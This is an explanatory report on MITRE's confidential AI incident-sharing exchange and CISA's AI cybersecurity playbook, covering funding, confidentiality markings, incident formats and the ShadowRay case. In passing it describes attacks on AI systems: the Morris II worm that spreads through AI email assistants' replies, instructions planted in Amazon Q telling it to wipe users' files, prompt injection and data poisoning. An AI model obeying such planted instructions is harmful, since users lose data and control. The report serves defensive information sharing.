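# MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative and CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

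## Confidential incident sharing and the bodies involved

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative and the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook are two American arrangements for confidentially telling other organizations about attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, announced its initiative on 2 October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for its receiver community, a trusted group that gets anonymized data about incidents elsewhere. At the launch, MITRE (2024) invited reports of "attacks or accidents", so failures that involve no attacker also count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the playbook on 14 January 2025. It guides organizations on voluntarily sharing information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative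 (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other agencies, and covers only cybersecurity incidents.

Both arrangements address companies' reluctance to report intrusions into their AI systems. A company that reports one may lose customers or draw the attention of a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, and a public account would help other attackers until engineers have fixed the vulnerability. The reporting company bears nearly all the burden, while most of the benefit goes to other companies running the same software, so one should expect too few reports unless somebody reduces that burden or offers something in return. MITRE tries to do both. IT Brew (2024) described MITRE's offer as a trade of an incident for a membership, though MITRE promises only to consider the submitter for membership.

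### Who runs the two arrangements, and who pays

MITRE's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that government grants provided about $2.458 billion of its $2.476 billion total revenue, or 99 percent. MITRE (2025) lists the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, among the sponsors of its research centers. MITRE has no shareholders or members and is governed by a board of 14 voting trustees, 11 of them independent. A company that shares an incident with MITRE is therefore not reporting to the government, but MITRE could not exist at its present size without government money.

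ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is MITRE's public knowledge base of the ways people attack AI. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker achieves it), and includes case studies and mitigations. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of conventional hacking methods. MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version with other collaborators in 2020, and three years later MITRE (2023) counted well over 100 government, academic and industry organizations in the project. MITRE controls ATLAS, but it is less clear who pays for its routine upkeep. A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) lists collaborators but no funder.

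The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which launched the incident initiative, is a privately funded part of MITRE. Its participants pay dues, fund its research projects and help steer the program, according to its *Get Involved* page, and the Center gives the results away. In 2024 MITRE ran the Center through MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that, according to MeriTalk, it had set up to work with the private sector. The Center now names MITRE itself as its operator. MITRE spent about $5.7 million on Engenuity in 2024, compared with $1.2 billion on its national security work.

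The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) reports that sixteen member organizations supported Secure AI, its 2024 program on AI. The collaborators included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, Verizon Business, CrowdStrike, Intel and Microsoft. Most of the companies on the full list either sell security or use AI in some other business, and few train large models.

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is funded by Congress. It defends federal networks and coordinates the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and banks. Most of that infrastructure is privately owned, so the agency needs companies to share information with it.

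CISA announced JCDC in August 2021. CISA's fact sheet *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative* described its purpose as joint planning by the public and private sectors against threats to critical infrastructure. CISA runs JCDC, and companies join as partners. Congress designated several federal bodies for the planning office behind it, including, according to CISA, U.S. Cyber Command, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Justice. When JCDC was new, Inside Cybersecurity quoted Mark Montgomery, who worked for the commission that had recommended such an office, on what Congress still had to do to authorize and fund it. CISA set up JCDC.AI, the AI community within JCDC, to bring together companies that provide AI, companies that secure it, and operators of critical infrastructure.

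### Vulnerability, incident, near miss

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. An incident is an event in which a system is harmed, causes harm, or is breached by an intruder. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A real case from ATLAS, with a small fictional detail added at the end, illustrates all three.

Ray is software for spreading AI computing work over many machines. One of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission to submit them. That missing check was a vulnerability even before anyone exploited it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that security scans omitted it because people were still disputing whether it was a flaw or a feature. For seven months, unknown attackers ran whatever jobs they liked on other people's machines, stole sensitive information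 and used the computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Each of those break-ins was an incident. The paper puts the cost to users at almost $1 billion without showing how it was calculated, so the figure is best read as a sign of scale.

Suppose a hospital administrator notices a stranger's job waiting in the queue and cuts the connection before it runs. No data leaks, and the hospital receives no bill. Other users of Ray could learn almost as much from this near miss as from a successful break-in, because the attacker, the method and the security gap are the same. But this is the kind of incident the hospital has the least reason to report, because no outsider knows about it and laws requiring hospitals to disclose leaked patient records probably don't apply.

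### Where a report can go

The hospital has several ways to share what happened, and one is to make it public. The best-known public database in security is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which MITRE operates on CISA's behalf and which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an entry that everyone can refer to. ATLAS similarly publishes case studies. A public entry reaches every user of the software, including those outside any sharing group, but it reaches attackers at the same time. A CVE entry also describes a weakness in a product, so it would not record that a particular hospital nearly lost its patients' records last week.

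It could instead tell a closed group whose members have agreed on how to handle what they hear. The established form of such a group in American industry is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which the companies of one industry run for themselves. A member that sees something suspicious tells the center's analysts, who compare it with other members' reports, leave out the member's name if it wishes, and circulate a warning with advice on what to do. FS-ISAC does this for financial firms, and it was one of the collaborators on the Secure AI project. MITRE also runs a closed exchange for aviation, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which it cites as a precedent for the AI initiative. The aviation industry uses ASIAS to pool safety data and find hazards before they cause accidents. The weakness of any such group is that it warns only its members,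 so a small firm outside it learns nothing until somebody publishes the information.

The hospital could also report the incident to a government agency such as CISA, which can compare the report with intelligence that no company has, warn other potential victims, and bring in investigators. But the FBI and the Department of Justice are members of JCDC, and a company's lawyers will consider that before they approve a frank account of its mistakes. Records held by the government may also be open to freedom-of-information requests. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses these concerns by protecting those who share certain cyber threat information. The hospital can use more than one route, and a confidential warning may well later become a public case study.

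### The tools of confidentiality

An intermediary that receives the hospital's report can protect the hospital's identity in two ways. In unattributed sharing, the intermediary knows the source but passes the information on without naming the source. The content may still identify the hospital, for instance if it mentions an unusual piece of equipment. In anonymized sharing, the intermediary also removes the details that identify those involved. This protects the hospital better, but another hospital may need to know about the equipment to tell whether it runs the same risk. The intermediary therefore has to judge how much to remove. MITRE's fact sheet on ATLAS mentions an attack on a facial recognition system at "a foreign tax authority" with losses of over $77 million. The fact sheet leaves out the name, but there cannot be many tax authorities that fit, and a reader who followed the news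 could probably identify it.

Removing names does not settle how far the information may travel afterwards. For that, security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color markings that a British government center devised in 1999. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it, and SecurityWeek dates the current version to 5 August 2022. The source chooses the label. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four of them, with a stricter variant of amber:

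| Label | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Tell nobody else. In a meeting, the information stays with the people present. |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Tell people in the recipient's own organization who need to know. |
| TLP:AMBER | Tell people in the organization, and its clients, who need to know in order to protect themselves. |
| TLP:GREEN | Tell peers and partner organizations in the same community, but not through public channels. |
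| TLP:CLEAR | Tell anyone, subject to copyright. |

The hospital might put TLP:RED on its account of how it left the interface exposed and TLP:AMBER on the attacker's network address, so that a security firm receiving the address could block it for its clients. TLP:GREEN gives less protection than it may seem to, because where the source has not defined "community", FIRST tells recipients to assume the whole cybersecurity and defense community. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission from the source. The standard contains no penalty for sharing without permission, so TLP works among people who expect to need one another's help again. FIRST also notes that the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws.

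Under the Chatham House Rule, people at a meeting may use whatever they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. TLP instead restricts where information goes, and a meeting can apply both. If the hospital's administrator spoke under the Rule and marked her slides TLP:GREEN, a listener could warn a partner firm about the missing permission check but could not post the warning on a public website or say that it came from a hospital.

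Confidential reports are more useful when computers can read them. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for describing cyber threats, and Colter and colleagues based MITRE's incident format on a STIX 2.1 "bundle," a container for small objects, each with a type and an identifier, and the links between them. A small bundle for the hospital's near miss might hold three objects: a vulnerability (the missing permission check in Ray), an attack pattern (sending unauthorized jobs to an exposed machine), and an indicator (the network address the stranger's job came from and the date from which it has been suspect). One link would connect the indicator to the attack pattern, and another the attack pattern to the vulnerability it exploits. The hospital's name would not appear in the bundle. A bank that received it could load it into its security software and search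 its own logs for the address within minutes. The Secure AI team also put the ATLAS catalog into STIX, which makes it easier for such a record to refer to an ATLAS technique instead of describing the attack from scratch.

### Events up to January 2025

- **Around 2022.** Members of the ATLAS community begin to share incidents with one another. The date is approximate: MITRE remarked in October 2024 that its initiative built on two years of such work.
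- **6 November 2023.** MITRE and Microsoft add attacks on generative AI to ATLAS. MITRE announces that the community will now concentrate on sharing incidents and vulnerabilities, and that the effort has grown beyond security to take in matters such as reliability, safety and privacy.
- **11 June 2024.** The Center launches the Secure AI project. A month later Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, asks more companies for expertise, money and data on AI incidents.
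- **13 June 2024.** CISA holds the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents, on the date given in Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). In a tabletop exercise the participants talk their way through an imagined emergency. More than 50 experts spend four hours on this one at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services take part, as do the FBI and the National Security Agency.
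- **September 2024.** The first version of MITRE's incident site goes online. MITRE announces the initiative on 2 October.
- **Later in 2024.** CISA runs another exercise, this time with AI companies and infrastructure operators that are building AI into their own systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants test a draft of the playbook.
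- **14 January 2025.** CISA publishes the playbook, two weeks after the end-of-year target it had set itself in June.

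## How MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative works

### From the form to the receivers

If the hospital that found a stranger's job in its Ray queue decides to tell MITRE, its administrator fills in a form on the public incident site. MITRE takes submissions from anyone, so the hospital doesn't have to belong to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense or pay it anything. Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, told IT Brew that MITRE deliberately kept the number of required fields small to make sharing easier. This seems right, because the hospital gains little by reporting, each required field gives its lawyers another reason to object, and even a report with few details is more useful to MITRE than no report.

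The terms a hospital accepts when it submits the form are less clear. According to a slide presentation on the project (Liaghati and Baker, 2024), organizations share incidents with MITRE under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE stores the reports in a protected database. MITRE mentioned neither when it announced the launch. Anyone can submit the form, so for an agreement to be in place, either the submitter must accept standard terms on the site or MITRE must follow up with a contract. The slides don't specify which. They also omit what a hospital's lawyer would look for first: who owns the report, whether the hospital can withdraw it, how long MITRE keeps it, and what MITRE would do if a court or one of its government sponsors asked to see it. The site's terms may answer some of these questions, but the material MITRE used to recruit contributors does not.

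MITRE then characterizes the incident, by working out what kind of attack or failure it was, and sanitizes the report. Colter and colleagues describe the result as "appropriately sanitized and technically focused" data. In the hospital's case, MITRE would presumably delete the hospital's name and anything about its staff or patients, but keep the details of the missing permission check, the attacker's method and the attacker's network address. MITRE has described the aim of this step but hardly any of the procedure. It has not announced who inside MITRE reads the raw report, or whether the hospital may check the sanitized version before anyone else receives it.

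MITRE has also described the anonymity in slightly different ways. According to IT Brew's account of the interview, MITRE sanitizes and anonymizes the incidents it receives. Liaghati and Baker wrote that data "can be anonymized", which could mean that anonymization is optional. MITRE probably does anonymize every incident, since it also promised anonymized data at the launch, but a cautious contributor would want that written into the agreement.

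Anonymity can also be temporary. A year after the ATLAS fact sheet withheld the name of the tax authority that lost $77 million, Liaghati and Baker identified it on a slide as the Shanghai Tax Authority. The case was public, so MITRE did not breach confidentiality by naming it.

Existing members of the receiver community should now get the anonymized data from the hospital's report, and MITRE should consider the hospital for membership. MITRE calls the receivers a "trusted community" without giving the criteria for trust. It has not announced how long a decision takes or whether a member that never reports again keeps its place.

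After the launch, MITRE had still not fully decided what members would receive. Liaghati and Baker showed a mock-up dashboard of aggregated trends, labeled "notional", and asked their audience to beta test the submission system and tell MITRE what information they wanted to receive. A bank could use such a dashboard to see which attacks on AI are becoming common and decide what to fix before it installs a chatbot, but not to identify a particular network address to block that day. MITRE promises "rapid" sharing, but Liaghati's stated goal in the IT Brew interview was to help organizations decide which risks to reduce first as they deploy more AI. That goal requires many reports and tolerates some delay, whereas an emergency warning needs only one report and loses most of its value within days.

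### What the form records

Colter and colleagues name four kinds of information that can help other defenders: the affected AI artifacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. An AI artifact is a component specific to AI, such as a trained model or its training data. In the hospital's case, the artifacts would be any models and datasets the stranger's job could have reached. The system would be the cluster of machines running Ray, and the users would be the departments that depend on it. Under detection, the hospital would have to write that an administrator happened to look at the queue, so other Ray users would learn that no automatic alarm went off.

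The real Ray break-ins show why the form needs to cover more than the AI components. Liaghati and Baker write that the flaw exposed passwords, private keys, credentials for production databases, and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Hardly any of this is specific to AI. A form that covered only models would have recorded a strange event in a computing cluster and missed most of the damage.

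MITRE based the format on the STIX 2.1 standard, which has object types for attackers, vulnerabilities, attack patterns and organizations, but not for trained models or training datasets. A format that records AI artifacts therefore has to extend the standard, which STIX allows.

*Position* (2024), a paper that proposes a competing taxonomy for AI security incidents, claims to cover a system's intended purpose and supply chain in more detail than MITRE does. Both kinds of detail would help recipients of incident reports. The same flaw matters more in a model that reads X-rays than in one that plans cafeteria menus, and a hospital that downloaded its model from a public repository needs to know whether the problem came with the download. But each extra question lengthens the form, and precise answers about purpose or suppliers make the submitter easier to identify, so a voluntary, confidential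 form should probably ask for less than a researcher would like.

The initiative accepts reports of accidents, but MITRE designed it around attacks. MITRE invited reports of "attacks or accidents" at the launch, and Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, promised anonymized information about "attacks and failures". Colter and colleagues write of "AI assurance" incidents, and Liaghati and Baker divide AI assurance into seven properties, including safety, reliability and freedom from harmful bias. Taken literally, these descriptions would allow the hospital to report a model that overlooked sick patients even if no attacker was involved. Such a report would fit the format poorly, because one of the four kinds of information concerns the attacker, STIX is a language for describing threats, and ATLAS catalogs only what adversaries do. The hospital could leave the attacker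 out, but its report would then have no ATLAS technique to refer to, and MITRE's analysts would have no common vocabulary for comparing it with other accidents.

Liaghati and Baker also invited organizations to submit successful red-teaming exercises, in which a company has people attack its own system to find weaknesses. They give Morris II as an example of an exercise and the Ray campaign as an example of an incident. Morris II is a demonstration worm that spreads between AI email assistants by copying its instructions into their automatic replies. Receivers need to know which kind they are reading about, because an exercise shows that an attack is possible, while an incident shows that somebody is already carrying it out.

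Anyone in the community can also propose techniques, mitigations and case studies directly to ATLAS, through new workflows announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). ATLAS is public, so the hospital should use the confidential form if it doesn't want to be publicly identified.

### Who supported the project, and who receives the data

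MITRE's sources give different numbers for the organizations behind the 2024 Secure AI project. On 30 September 2024 Colter and colleagues named fifteen:

- three banks (Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered) and FS-ISAC, the sharing center for financial firms;
- five security companies (AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer);
- Fujitsu, Intel and Microsoft;
- the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, and Verizon Business.

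Two days later MITRE published the same list with one addition, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing. This brought the total to sixteen organizations, the number Sundar also gave in 2025. The Alliance either joined at the last moment or was left off the first list by mistake.

Not all of the project's supporters funded it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v1.0* page lists "funding research participants" separately from "non-profit participants". FS-ISAC and the Cloud Security Alliance presumably belong to the second group.

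The project's next phase, which ended with the ATLAS updates of April 2026, also involved sixteen organizations, according to Cunningham and Dotter. Ten continued from 2024, and the six new ones are Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria. BlueRock, Cato Networks, the Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer and Intel no longer appear.

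Microsoft is the only company on either list that arguably trains some of the most capable general-purpose models, and it has long sold OpenAI's models alongside its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither list. Their absence matters because a developer can see attacks on its model across thousands of customers, while a bank sees only the attacks on itself. The banks and hospitals still know things that a developer doesn't, such as which internal systems an attacker reached through the model. We also can't tell from the lists who submits incidents. Anthropic, for example, could have filed a report through the public site without joining the project.

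The lists also don't show who receives the data. A company can both support the project and belong to the receiver community, but nothing MITRE has announced implies that supporters are automatically receivers. Press coverage has blurred the difference. The headline of Security On Screen's *Cato Networks joins MITRE AI Incident Sharing Initiative* suggests that the company belongs to the exchange, but MITRE's own announcement confirms only that Cato Networks collaborated on Secure AI.

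In its announcements, MITRE does not name any members of the receiver community or say how many there are. This is a drawback for the hospital because its anonymity depends on what the readers already know. A competitor across town might recognize the hospital from a description of its computing cluster, even if a bank in London would not. Security vendors might also be among the readers, and they have a commercial reason to identify organizations that need help.

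There is a decent argument for keeping members' names secret, though. If organizations join by submitting an incident, a published list of members would reveal which organizations have had one. MITRE could instead publish only the number of members, perhaps by industry, so that contributors could judge how widely their reports might be shared without learning who the members are.

### Sharing in person

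People also share incidents by word of mouth. CISA's playbook describes sharing events for invited participants, called "saloons", held under the Chatham House Rule. At one of these, the hospital's administrator could tell the Ray story herself. A bank's engineer could ask her what the stranger's job looked like in the logs, and she might remember something she hadn't thought to put in a form.

If the hospital uses the website's form, MITRE knows the source but the receivers don't. At a saloon, everyone in the room knows the source, and the hospital relies on them to keep quiet about it. That trust is reasonable in a small group whose members expect to meet again, but less so as the group grows. An event also leaves no searchable record unless somebody writes up the incident afterwards. However, an invitation need not depend on having had an incident, so the events could reach organizations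 that have nothing to submit. MITRE did not mention the saloons when it launched the initiative, and it is not clear how to get invited.

### MITRE's comparison with CVE and ASIAS

Colter and colleagues compare the initiative with two programs MITRE already operates, CVE (the public list of vulnerabilities) and ASIAS (the aviation safety exchange). The three handle information quite differently.

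| | CVE | ASIAS | AI Incident Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Publicly disclosed weaknesses in products | Flight data, safety reports, air traffic and weather records | Reports of attacks, accidents and red-teaming exercises |
| Source | Over 400 authorized organizations that write the records | Aircraft operators, the government and other aviation bodies | Anyone |
| Readers | Everyone | Participants and aviation safety teams | Organizations that MITRE admits |
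| Way in | None needed | Sign a memorandum or accept the program's principles | Submit an incident, then wait for MITRE's decision |

CVE is the weaker comparison because it depends on publicity, whereas an exchange of confidential incidents has to limit what becomes public. For example, the flaw in Ray has a CVE number, CVE-2023-48022, so a software vendor, a maker of security scanners and a hospital can be sure that they mean the same flaw.

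CVE also spreads the work across many organizations. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports that authorized organizations in 40 countries now produce the records, and that the list grew from 321 entries in 1999 to over 240,000 by October 2024. In the AI initiative, every report goes through MITRE, so information can be shared only as fast as MITRE's analysts can process it. A shared vocabulary is valuable in both programs, but it is uncertain which AI vulnerabilities belong on the CVE list. Liaghati and Baker reported that MITRE was working with CVE's board and its AI working group to clarify this.

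ASIAS is much closer, since it also depends on companies trusting MITRE with information that could embarrass them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry started it in 2007. According to ASIAS's *About* page, the program collects data from operators, removes identifying details such as the names in safety reports, and combines the different records of a flight. Analysts can then read a pilot's account of a bad approach alongside the flight recorder's measurements and the surveillance track. They look for hazards that recur across airlines, and safety teams from government and industry develop voluntary remedies. Airlines can also compare themselves with an anonymous average.

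According to ASIAS's *About* pages, the aviation industry's safety team adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS information in 2014, without an accident or incident to prompt them. In 2022, ASIAS analysis helped bring about a new, slightly offset approach path to a runway in Denver, where aircraft landing on parallel runways risked colliding.

Ed Walsh, who headed MITRE's aviation safety analysis, recalled in a MITRE article that the company had to show its partners it could protect their data and keep it anonymous. MITRE has since applied the same approach to healthcare fraud, children's hospitals, car safety and tax fraud. It can point to this record when it offers to act as an intermediary between competitors who don't trust one another.

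The AI initiative differs from ASIAS in several ways, most seriously in the data it collects. Most ASIAS data comes from ordinary flights, so its analysts can calculate how often approaches go wrong and whether that rate is rising. The AI initiative collects only incidents. If MITRE received five reports of poisoned training data one year and fifteen the next, attacks might have tripled, detection might have improved, or ten companies might have wanted to join the receiver community. MITRE couldn't tell which from the reports alone. To imitate ASIAS properly, it would need companies to share routine logs of how their AI systems behave, which is a far larger request than asking them to fill out a short form.

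Aviation also rarely has an opponent; its hazards are usually things like thunderstorms and confusing runway markings. An attacker who learned what the receiver community knew about AI incidents could change methods or rush to exploit a gap before members closed it, so MITRE has to restrict the data even after removing the names. The tax exchange, which MITRE mentions less often, may be a better model in this respect because fraudsters also adapt. MITRE collects tax data from the Internal Revenue Service, state revenue departments and tax companies, and gives anonymized results back to analysts trying to stop fraud.

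The published rules also differ. ASIAS promises that participants' data will not be used to punish anyone, that each participant owns what it submits, and that no other participant can access it directly. An older ASIAS page describes an executive board of government and industry representatives that authorizes the analyses. The Federal Register (2025) traces a newer and broader aviation safety body back to that board. MITRE has not announced a similar board with contributors on it, or a similar promise about ownership, for AI incidents. The promise not to punish matters in aviation because the FAA, which regulates the airlines, takes part in the program. No regulator takes part in MITRE's AI exchange, so the hospital doesn't have to worry about reporting its mistakes to one, but it also has no promise of protection from anyone with the power to punish it.

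It would be unfair to expect MITRE's initiative to have as many participants as ASIAS, which started seventeen years earlier. Seven airlines signed up for ASIAS in 2007, and it had only 42 participants five years later, compared with more than 275 in 2025. However, ASIAS publishes its full list of members, and an airline can appear on it without admitting to an incident.

### Letting members in through submission

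Requiring organizations to contribute before they receive helps a new exchange build up data, since most would wait for someone else to begin if they could join first and report later. The rule also keeps out organizations that are merely curious. An organization that has told MITRE about an embarrassing incident of its own also has a reason to respect the arrangement, because it needs the other members to do the same.

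The rule is easy to abuse. A company could submit something trivial to get in and then never report again. An attacker with a shell company could invent an incident to read what defenders have learned. MITRE's safeguard is presumably the word "considered", which leaves it free to refuse, but outsiders can't judge how well this works without knowing what MITRE checks.

The more troubling objection is that organizations that haven't yet had an incident have nothing to trade for the data, though they may need it most. NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing*, from the business aviation association, argues that sharing is especially valuable to operators whose own flights generate too little data to reveal their risks. A small hospital about to install its first AI system is in the same position, with a lot to learn from other hospitals but no incident of its own to report.

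An organization may also have no incident to report because it failed to notice one. The rule therefore favors organizations that are already best able to protect themselves, since those with large security teams are more likely than those with weak monitoring to find intruders, report them and be able to ask to join. ASIAS avoids this problem because an airline with no incidents can still contribute its routine flight data.

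MITRE could reply that it never described submission as the only way to join, and that published ATLAS case studies eventually reach everyone. It also invites organizations to submit red-teaming exercises, which makes the rule easier to meet. The small hospital could hire a security firm to attack its new system before any patient depends on it, then send MITRE the findings. A small hospital may not have the money for this, but the exercise would give it something to submit, and MITRE would learn about the weakness before an attacker used it.

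## What the MITRE initiative has produced

### How much use the exchange gets

MITRE has not published how many organizations have submitted incident reports. Its announcements, its project reports and Liaghati's interview with IT Brew give no count of submissions, members of the receiver community, or reports passed on to those members. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives other figures, including 52 research projects in six years, more than 1,100 researchers in 38 countries, and over 50 members and data contributors, but it offers only an invitation to take part in the incident exchange.

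Liaghati and Baker listed "incident sharing metrics & mechanisms" among the needs that MITRE's Secure AI project would meet. The metrics could be statistics about the exchange or ways of measuring the incidents themselves. MITRE has not published results of either kind.

Public trackers of AI incidents publish their numbers, but outsiders cannot tell how many reports MITRE has. In August 2025, Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* introduced MITRE's site alongside two public trackers. The AI Incident Database had compiled reports on 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents, and a mostly automated OECD tracker was adding about 330 reports a month. The article's introduction gave no figure for MITRE. A direct comparison would be unfair anyway, because the public trackers collect what is already public, and thirty detailed reports from companies' own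 security teams could be more useful to a bank than a thousand press clippings.

So the hospital can't judge whether the data it might receive would justify the risk of reporting. A lawmaker who wants to know if voluntary, confidential reporting works for AI can't cite the initiative as a success or a failure. A count of reports wouldn't settle that question, since companies could submit trivial incidents to gain entry. Knowing how long a report takes to reach members, and whether any member has fixed something because of one, would help more.

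Anti-Corruption Report also dates the launch of MITRE's site to April 2025, which is probably a mistake. Colter and colleagues announced the first version in September 2024, and MITRE gave the address of the submission form in its press release of 2 October. MITRE may have rebuilt the site in April 2025, but Sundar mentioned no relaunch when he set out the project's next phase on 9 May, and he credited the launch to the 2024 program.

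### ShadowRay

In the 2024 release, Colter and colleagues highlighted the series of break-ins through Ray that security researchers call ShadowRay. The case is useful for judging what a defender can learn from a case study and where MITRE gets its cases.

Researchers had told Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, about five flaws. According to Oligo Security, the firm that later discovered the attacks, Anyscale promptly dealt with four of them in version 2.8.1. It left the fifth, a missing permission check on the interface that accepts jobs, because it considered this a design decision. Ray was meant to run inside a safe network, where the check would be unnecessary. Anyscale had a point, since Ray's makers had warned against putting a cluster on the open internet. However, the July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) notes that Ray's default configuration may expose the cluster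 to the internet. Some operators could therefore have exposed their clusters unintentionally.

Security scans skipped the disputed flaw, so an operator could install every fix Anyscale offered, get a clean scan result, and still let any stranger run jobs on its machines. MITRE dates the start of the campaign to 5 September 2023, and Oligo made it public in March 2024. Techzine reports that Anyscale offered help in finding exposed ports only after that.

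The figure of almost $1 billion is uncertain because two sources disagree about what it measures. Colter and colleagues present it as what users had to pay for hijacked machines and computing time. The ATLAS case study attributes it to Oligo's researchers and describes it as the value of the compromised machines, which can be far more than their owners lost. If the ATLAS description is right, the figure measures how much hardware the attackers could reach, and the victims' losses are unknown.

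The case shows that a clean scan does not prove a system is safe, so the hospital should check from outside its own network whether anyone can reach Ray's job interface. If so, it should close the port or require a login. It should also check the job queue regularly, since an unfamiliar job may be the only sign of an intruder. If it finds one, it should replace every password and key the cluster could read, because the intruder may already have copied them.

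Many operators did not act on any of this. In November 2025 attackers used the same flaw in a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0. By then the flaw had a CVE number, an ATLAS case study and twenty months of publicity. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* describes two waves. The first ran from the code-hosting site GitLab until the account was shut on 5 November, and the second began from GitHub on 10 November. The attackers limited their use of processing power to avoid attention, disguised their programs as normal system activity, and competed with other cryptocurrency miners for control of the machines. An exchange limited to trusted members would have been even less likely to reach the operators who had missed this public information.

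The ShadowRay case did not come from MITRE's exchange. Oligo published its report on the campaign in March 2024, six months before MITRE's submission form existed. ATLAS lists Oligo's research team as the reporter and cites four public references, including Oligo's report and Anyscale's response. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK also cites Oligo's report.

The case still illustrates why someone would want an exchange. Oligo Security found that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers across various sectors. If one victim had noticed a compromise in the autumn of 2023 and reported it in confidence, others could have closed the interface months earlier. This assumes that MITRE's analysts would have taken the report seriously while Ray's maintainer was denying that there was a flaw.

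### Where other case studies come from

ATLAS had 68 case studies by July 2026. It labels each one as a real incident or a researchers' exercise. Of the 55 highest-numbered case studies, which include everything from the 2024 release onwards, 41 are exercises and 14 are incidents. All but one cite at least one public source. The exception is a test in which iProov fooled a facial recognition service with deepfake images. iProov may well have sent it to MITRE directly, but the case study names the company, so it isn't an anonymized report.

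The table shows six recent additions, with the dates on which their sources made them public and on which MITRE created the ATLAS record.

| Case study | Type | Made public by | Public | In ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites with altered logos | Incident | Norton researchers | December 2022 | 29 September 2025 |
| LAMEHUG malware in Ukraine | Incident | Ukrainian authorities | July 2025 | 24 December 2025 |
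| Wiping instructions in Amazon Q | Incident | Amazon | July 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| SesameOp malware | Incident | Microsoft | 3 November 2025 | 24 December 2025 |
| Copying of Claude's abilities | Incident | Anthropic | 23 February 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Secrets leaked by Claude Code on GitHub | Exercise | Microsoft | 5 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 |

The Amazon case is a near miss of the kind that companies have little reason to report. In July 2025 somebody inserted instructions into an extension for Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the extension for about a week before withdrawing it. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so no customer was harmed. But the code was in a public repository and the news site 404 Media covered the story, whereas the hospital's near miss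 would leave no public record.

A source can also describe a case more dramatically than ATLAS does. Trend Micro openly submitted a study to ATLAS and described it as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but ATLAS labels it an exercise. The researchers had found over 8,000 exposed registries (stores of packaged software), some containing AI models, and most of the registries would have let a stranger alter the contents. This is a serious weakness, but counting it as an attack would overstate how often attackers poison models in practice.

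The ATLAS records show that the public catalog has grown without any visible contribution from the confidential exchange. The exchange may still contain reports. MITRE promised its members anonymized data, which it could provide without publishing any report as a case study. A company might also have told MITRE about an incident privately before disclosing it publicly.

ATLAS gained eight incidents between May 2025 and the end of March 2026, and only Amazon and Anthropic were clearly reporting attacks on their own products. Most of the others came from security firms, which have a commercial reason to publish. A security firm can explain how a piece of malware works, but it often doesn't know how the victim noticed the intruder or which internal systems the intruder reached. Public sources therefore often leave out these details, which the exchange was supposed to collect.

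### The plan of May 2025 and the results of May 2026

Sundar's plan for the second phase of Secure AI was to expand ATLAS, "expedite AI incident sharing", produce vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce, and help organizations imitate attacks on their own AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter reported the results a year later.

The expansion of ATLAS went well. MITRE added over 45 techniques and sub-techniques (more specific versions of a technique), over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. The last figure is consistent with the data file, which shows 25 new case studies between the plan and the end of March 2026. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. The file shows no new case studies between late April and late September 2025, but new or revised entries every month since December.

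A new filter separates techniques that attackers have used from those that researchers have only demonstrated or consider feasible, which should help a small security team decide where to begin. The work on imitating attacks is less advanced. The project team wrote guidance and initial scenarios in which attackers use prompt injection (text that an AI system mistakes for instructions) against a company's chatbot, but the code was still awaiting public release in May 2026.

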